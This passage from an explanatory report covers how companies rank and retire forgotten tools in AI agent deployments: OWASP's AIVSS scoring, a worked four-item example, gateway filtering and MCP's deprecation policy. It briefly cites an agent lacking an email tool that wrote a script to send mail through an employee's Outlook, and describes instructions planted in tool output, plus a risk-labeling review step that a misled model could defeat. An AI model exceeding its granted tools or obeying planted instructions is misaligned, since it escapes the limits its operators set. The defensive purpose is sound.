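The threat multiplier is 1 if the flaw is under attack, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. The example's CVSS 4.0 vector is much the same as the Kubernetes one and scores 8.7. The ten values add up to 8, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0, and the final score is 9.7. With strong safeguards, the same agent would score 6.5. Tested safeguards lower the score by about three times as much as the agent's autonomy, tools and other features raise it, which seems a sensible balance.

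The scheme is less useful for deciding which problem to fix first. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven are in the "critical" band and three are in "high". OWASP advises assessors not to use decimals to rank findings within a band, so a team with these ten problems would have seven tied for first place. The examples all assume weak safeguards, so scores in real assessments might spread out more. None of the scheme's ten features concerns whether anybody owns or uses the operation, although OWASP lists the lack of an authoritative tool inventory as a risk elsewhere in the document.

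In F5's API security product, shadow status and zombie status each contribute to an endpoint's risk score, but F5 does not give the weights. F5 advises users to add a shadow endpoint to the inventory if it is legitimate and block it if not, and to ask a zombie endpoint's owner whether to retire it. Adding an endpoint to the inventory may improve its score but does not change the endpoint itself, so someone still has to check who can call it.

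No one seems to have published a test of whether the shadow or zombie operations that a ranking scheme placed highest were the ones attackers or agents later misused. OWASP describes its 0.67 value as "provisional" and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments. EPSS comes closest, because its developers fit it to records of actual exploitation and can compare its forecasts with later events, but it covers only flaws with CVE numbers. For everything else, a ranking is a judgment, and a team should record its reasons so that others can challenge them.

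### Four items in order

Suppose a company finds these four items on the same day:

- **An expired server address.** One agent's configuration still contains the address of a server whose domain anyone can now register. Next to it is a fixed key that can change the company's source code.
- **An unused agent.** Nobody has ever used it, but every employee can open it, and it holds an administrator's key to the customer database.
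- **An unlisted delete tool.** A server on the internal network will delete orders for any client with a valid token. A monthly clean-up job calls the tool, and the company backs up its orders every night.
- **An idle weather tool.** It fetches public forecasts without credentials, and nobody has called it for 90 days.

| Question | Expired address | Unused agent | Delete tool | Weather tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
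| Who can reach it? | anyone who buys the domain | all staff | clients with a token | one agent |
| Does a check stand in the way? | no | no, beyond being staff | token only | not needed for public data |
| What is at stake? | source code | all customer data | a day's orders | almost nothing |
| Whose credentials? | the company's | an administrator's | the server's | none |
| Does the agent read untrusted text? | yes, if a stranger runs the server | no | yes | yes, in the forecasts |
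| Is there an owner? | no | no | yes, for the job | no |
| Would closing it break anything? | no | no | the monthly job | no |

The expired address ranks first because a stranger could take it over for a few dollars, and the agent would then send them the key without anybody making a mistake. The server no longer works, so the company loses nothing by deleting the line from the configuration and cancelling the key, which might take ten minutes.

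The unused agent ranks second. It could do the most damage of the four, but an outsider would first have to get into an employee's account or steal the agent's key. If the agent also read email from customers, an outsider could reach it by sending a message, and it would rank first. Cancelling its key breaks nothing, so a team should deal with this item and the first one the same morning.

The delete tool comes third because a caller needs a token and the tool's name, and because backups limit the loss. It also takes more work to close because the clean-up job depends on it. The team can restrict the tool to that job today and decide later whether to replace it. Without backups, it would probably rank above the unused agent.

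The weather tool comes last because its only real danger is that a forecast might contain planted instructions, and those can't do harm until somebody calls the tool. The team can remove it at the next routine clean-up.

CVE scores would not produce this order. Only the delete tool resembles the kind of flaw that gets a number, and it comes third.

### Five steps to close an operation

The first step is to assign an owner, a named person who can decide whether the operation should exist. If the owner decides to keep it, the operation should be documented and have a proper check. Tool 10 in the earlier example, which is undocumented but often called, is probably one to keep.

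The second step is to refuse calls to the operation. Removing a tool from the list the agent sees is not enough, as the Kubernetes flaw showed. A warning in the description not to use the tool is also insufficient, because a model may ignore it and an attacker certainly will. A refusal in the server or gateway is also easy to undo if the owner has misjudged who needs the tool.

Third, the owner revokes the operation's credentials at the service that issued them, so that anyone who copied them can't use the service without the tool. If the credentials may have leaked, the owner should do this first, even if it breaks something. If other tools share the credentials, they need new ones before the owner revokes the old ones.

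The fourth step is to watch for refused calls during at least one full cycle of any scheduled work. Each one comes from a program or person that still depends on the operation, or from someone who should not be calling it.

The last step is to remove the code, because until then a change to the settings could bring the tool back. The owner should also remove old releases from the machines that run them, record the removal in the specification, and call the tool by name again to confirm that it fails.

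tianpan.co recommends a slower sequence for tools that agents share. The team marks the tool as deprecated, logs its calls until there have been ninety days of almost none, then offers it only to agents whose configuration asks for it, and finally deletes it. This turns one risky decision into several that the team can reverse. But it leaves the tool callable throughout the ninety days, which is reasonable for the weather tool and far too long for the unused agent.

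The same article proposes that owners confirm each quarter that their tools are still needed, and that any tool whose owner does not reply should automatically enter this process. This seems the most useful part of the advice, because most companies keep a tool until somebody acts to remove it.

Removing a tool doesn't prevent the action if the agent has another way to perform it. *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, by bengreenberg, describes an agent without an email tool that wrote a script and sent a message through an employee's Outlook.

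### One filter for listing and calling

A gateway between agents and servers can apply the second step to many tools at once. Salapa (2026), in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises*, describes one that uses a company's existing staff groups. In outline, it works like this:

```
visible(caller)    = the tools that the caller's groups may use
list(caller)       = visible(caller)
call(caller, tool) = run the tool if it is in visible(caller);
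                     otherwise refuse
```

When a call arrives, the gateway works out the caller's list of permitted tools again and checks that the tool the model named is on it. The gateway uses only one set of permissions, which avoids the Kubernetes server's problem of two sets getting out of step. It also gives the same refusal for a forbidden tool as for a name that doesn't exist, so a caller can't find out which tools exist by guessing names.

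In the example with thirteen tools, suppose a guest's groups allow only tools 1 to 5. The guest can't run tool 7, even after reading about it in a manual. Nobody can run tools 10 to 12 through the gateway, because they are not in its catalogue. Anyone who connected directly to the server could still run them, so the server must accept connections only from the gateway.

Salapa's full design gives up some of this protection. It provides one general-purpose request tool for each system, such as a document store or a database, and the model writes its own requests. The filter controls which systems a caller can use, but not which operations within them. A forgotten operation in the document store would be available to anyone whose credential covers it, so those credentials have to be narrow.

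The design also requires the model to label each call as risky or safe. A second instance of the agent reviews the calls labeled risky and passes any it can't clear to a person. This should catch some honest mistakes, but it is weak protection against planted instructions, because a model that an attacker has misled may label a harmful call as safe.

Every deployment is registered automatically, along with its owner and purpose. This would prevent many new shadow operations, but only in software that staff deploy through the official route.

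### How MCP retires its own features

The Model Context Protocol adopted a formal deprecation policy in 2026 that classifies each feature as active, deprecated or removed. A feature must normally stay deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it as deprecated. The proposal to deprecate it must give a reason and either explain how users can migrate or state that they don't need to.

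The twelve-month minimum can shrink to ninety days if a feature has a published security advisory or is known to have been exploited, and the risk can't be reduced without removing the feature. After the minimum period, the maintainers decide whether to remove the feature, which may stay deprecated for much longer.

The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated roots, sampling and logging, but under the deprecation policy the maintainers can't remove them in the revision planned for March 2027. They could remove HTTP+SSE, an older transport, in that revision. The policy gave it a grace period of only three months because the specification had already described it as deprecated for more than a year. As of the July revision, the protocol's register of deprecated features listed none removed under the policy.

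The largest recent removal skipped deprecation. According to the API company Zuplo, the July revision of the standard deleted sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first. Most servers still accepted the handshake months later, so deleting a feature from a standard does not remove it from software already running.

MCP's deprecation policy covers features of the protocol, not the tools on individual servers. Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, argues that companies should apply the same rules to their own tools. Each tool would have an owner and a version number, and each retired tool would have a published end date and a named replacement. Nwodo's main worry is old versions that keep responding, slightly wrongly, after a team has released a better one, rather than attackers.

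The idea is sound, but twelve months is a long time for a company's own tools. The protocol's maintainers need that long because, as they acknowledge, they have no shared data on who uses a feature. A company that logs its tool calls can identify the remaining users and ask them to move, which may take a week.

### Whether old names should keep working

Sources disagree about how to handle renamed tools. tianpan.co's *MCP Tool Deprecation* argues that teams should keep the old name working, because models keep producing names they learned in training. In its example, a team renames `get_user_email` to `lookup_contact`, and six weeks later about 3% of one agent's tool calls still fail because they use the old name. The 3% is hypothetical, but experiments have found that models make more errors when tools are renamed.

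When a tool's name changes, a programmer who sees the resulting error can correct the program, but a model may retry the old name, invent another or apologise to the user, and the tool's owner may never find out. The article therefore advises listing both names, forwarding calls from the old name to the new tool, and logging each forwarded call. The team would remove the old name once these calls had stayed below a chosen level for two weeks in a row, rather than on a fixed date.

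Similarly, GitHub's MCP server silently translates old tool names in users' settings to new ones, according to Glama's copy of GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide*. A configuration that mentions `get_issue` therefore still works now that the tool is called `issue_read`.

Security practice favours removing dead tools, for reasons tianpan.co gives in its article on them. An injected instruction can make the agent call any tool it has. Each tool definition also takes up 200 to 800 tokens (the units of text a model processes) in every request, and a leftover tool with a similar name makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. Listing one tool under two names brings back both the extra token use and the difficulty of choosing.

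Much of the disagreement goes away if the team separates the tool's name from the code behind it. An old name that only forwards to the new tool gives callers no new abilities, as long as the new tool's check runs after the forwarding. If a gateway checks the name before the server translates it, a rule that blocks the new name, `lookup_contact`, could let the old one, `get_user_email`, through. Keeping the old function is much worse because its flaws remain. For a simple rename, it makes sense to keep the old name for a while but delete the old code immediately.

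If a tool's owner withdrew it because it was dangerous, or if it has no replacement, calls to it should return an error. Some agents may handle the error badly, but a failed task is usually easier to fix than a deleted database.

A team can use both a date and a traffic level to decide when to remove an old tool name. Removing it on a set date may cut off people who still need the tool, but traffic may never fall low enough if models keep guessing the old name. The team could promise to keep the name until a certain date, then remove it once calls have nearly stopped, or on a final date regardless of traffic.
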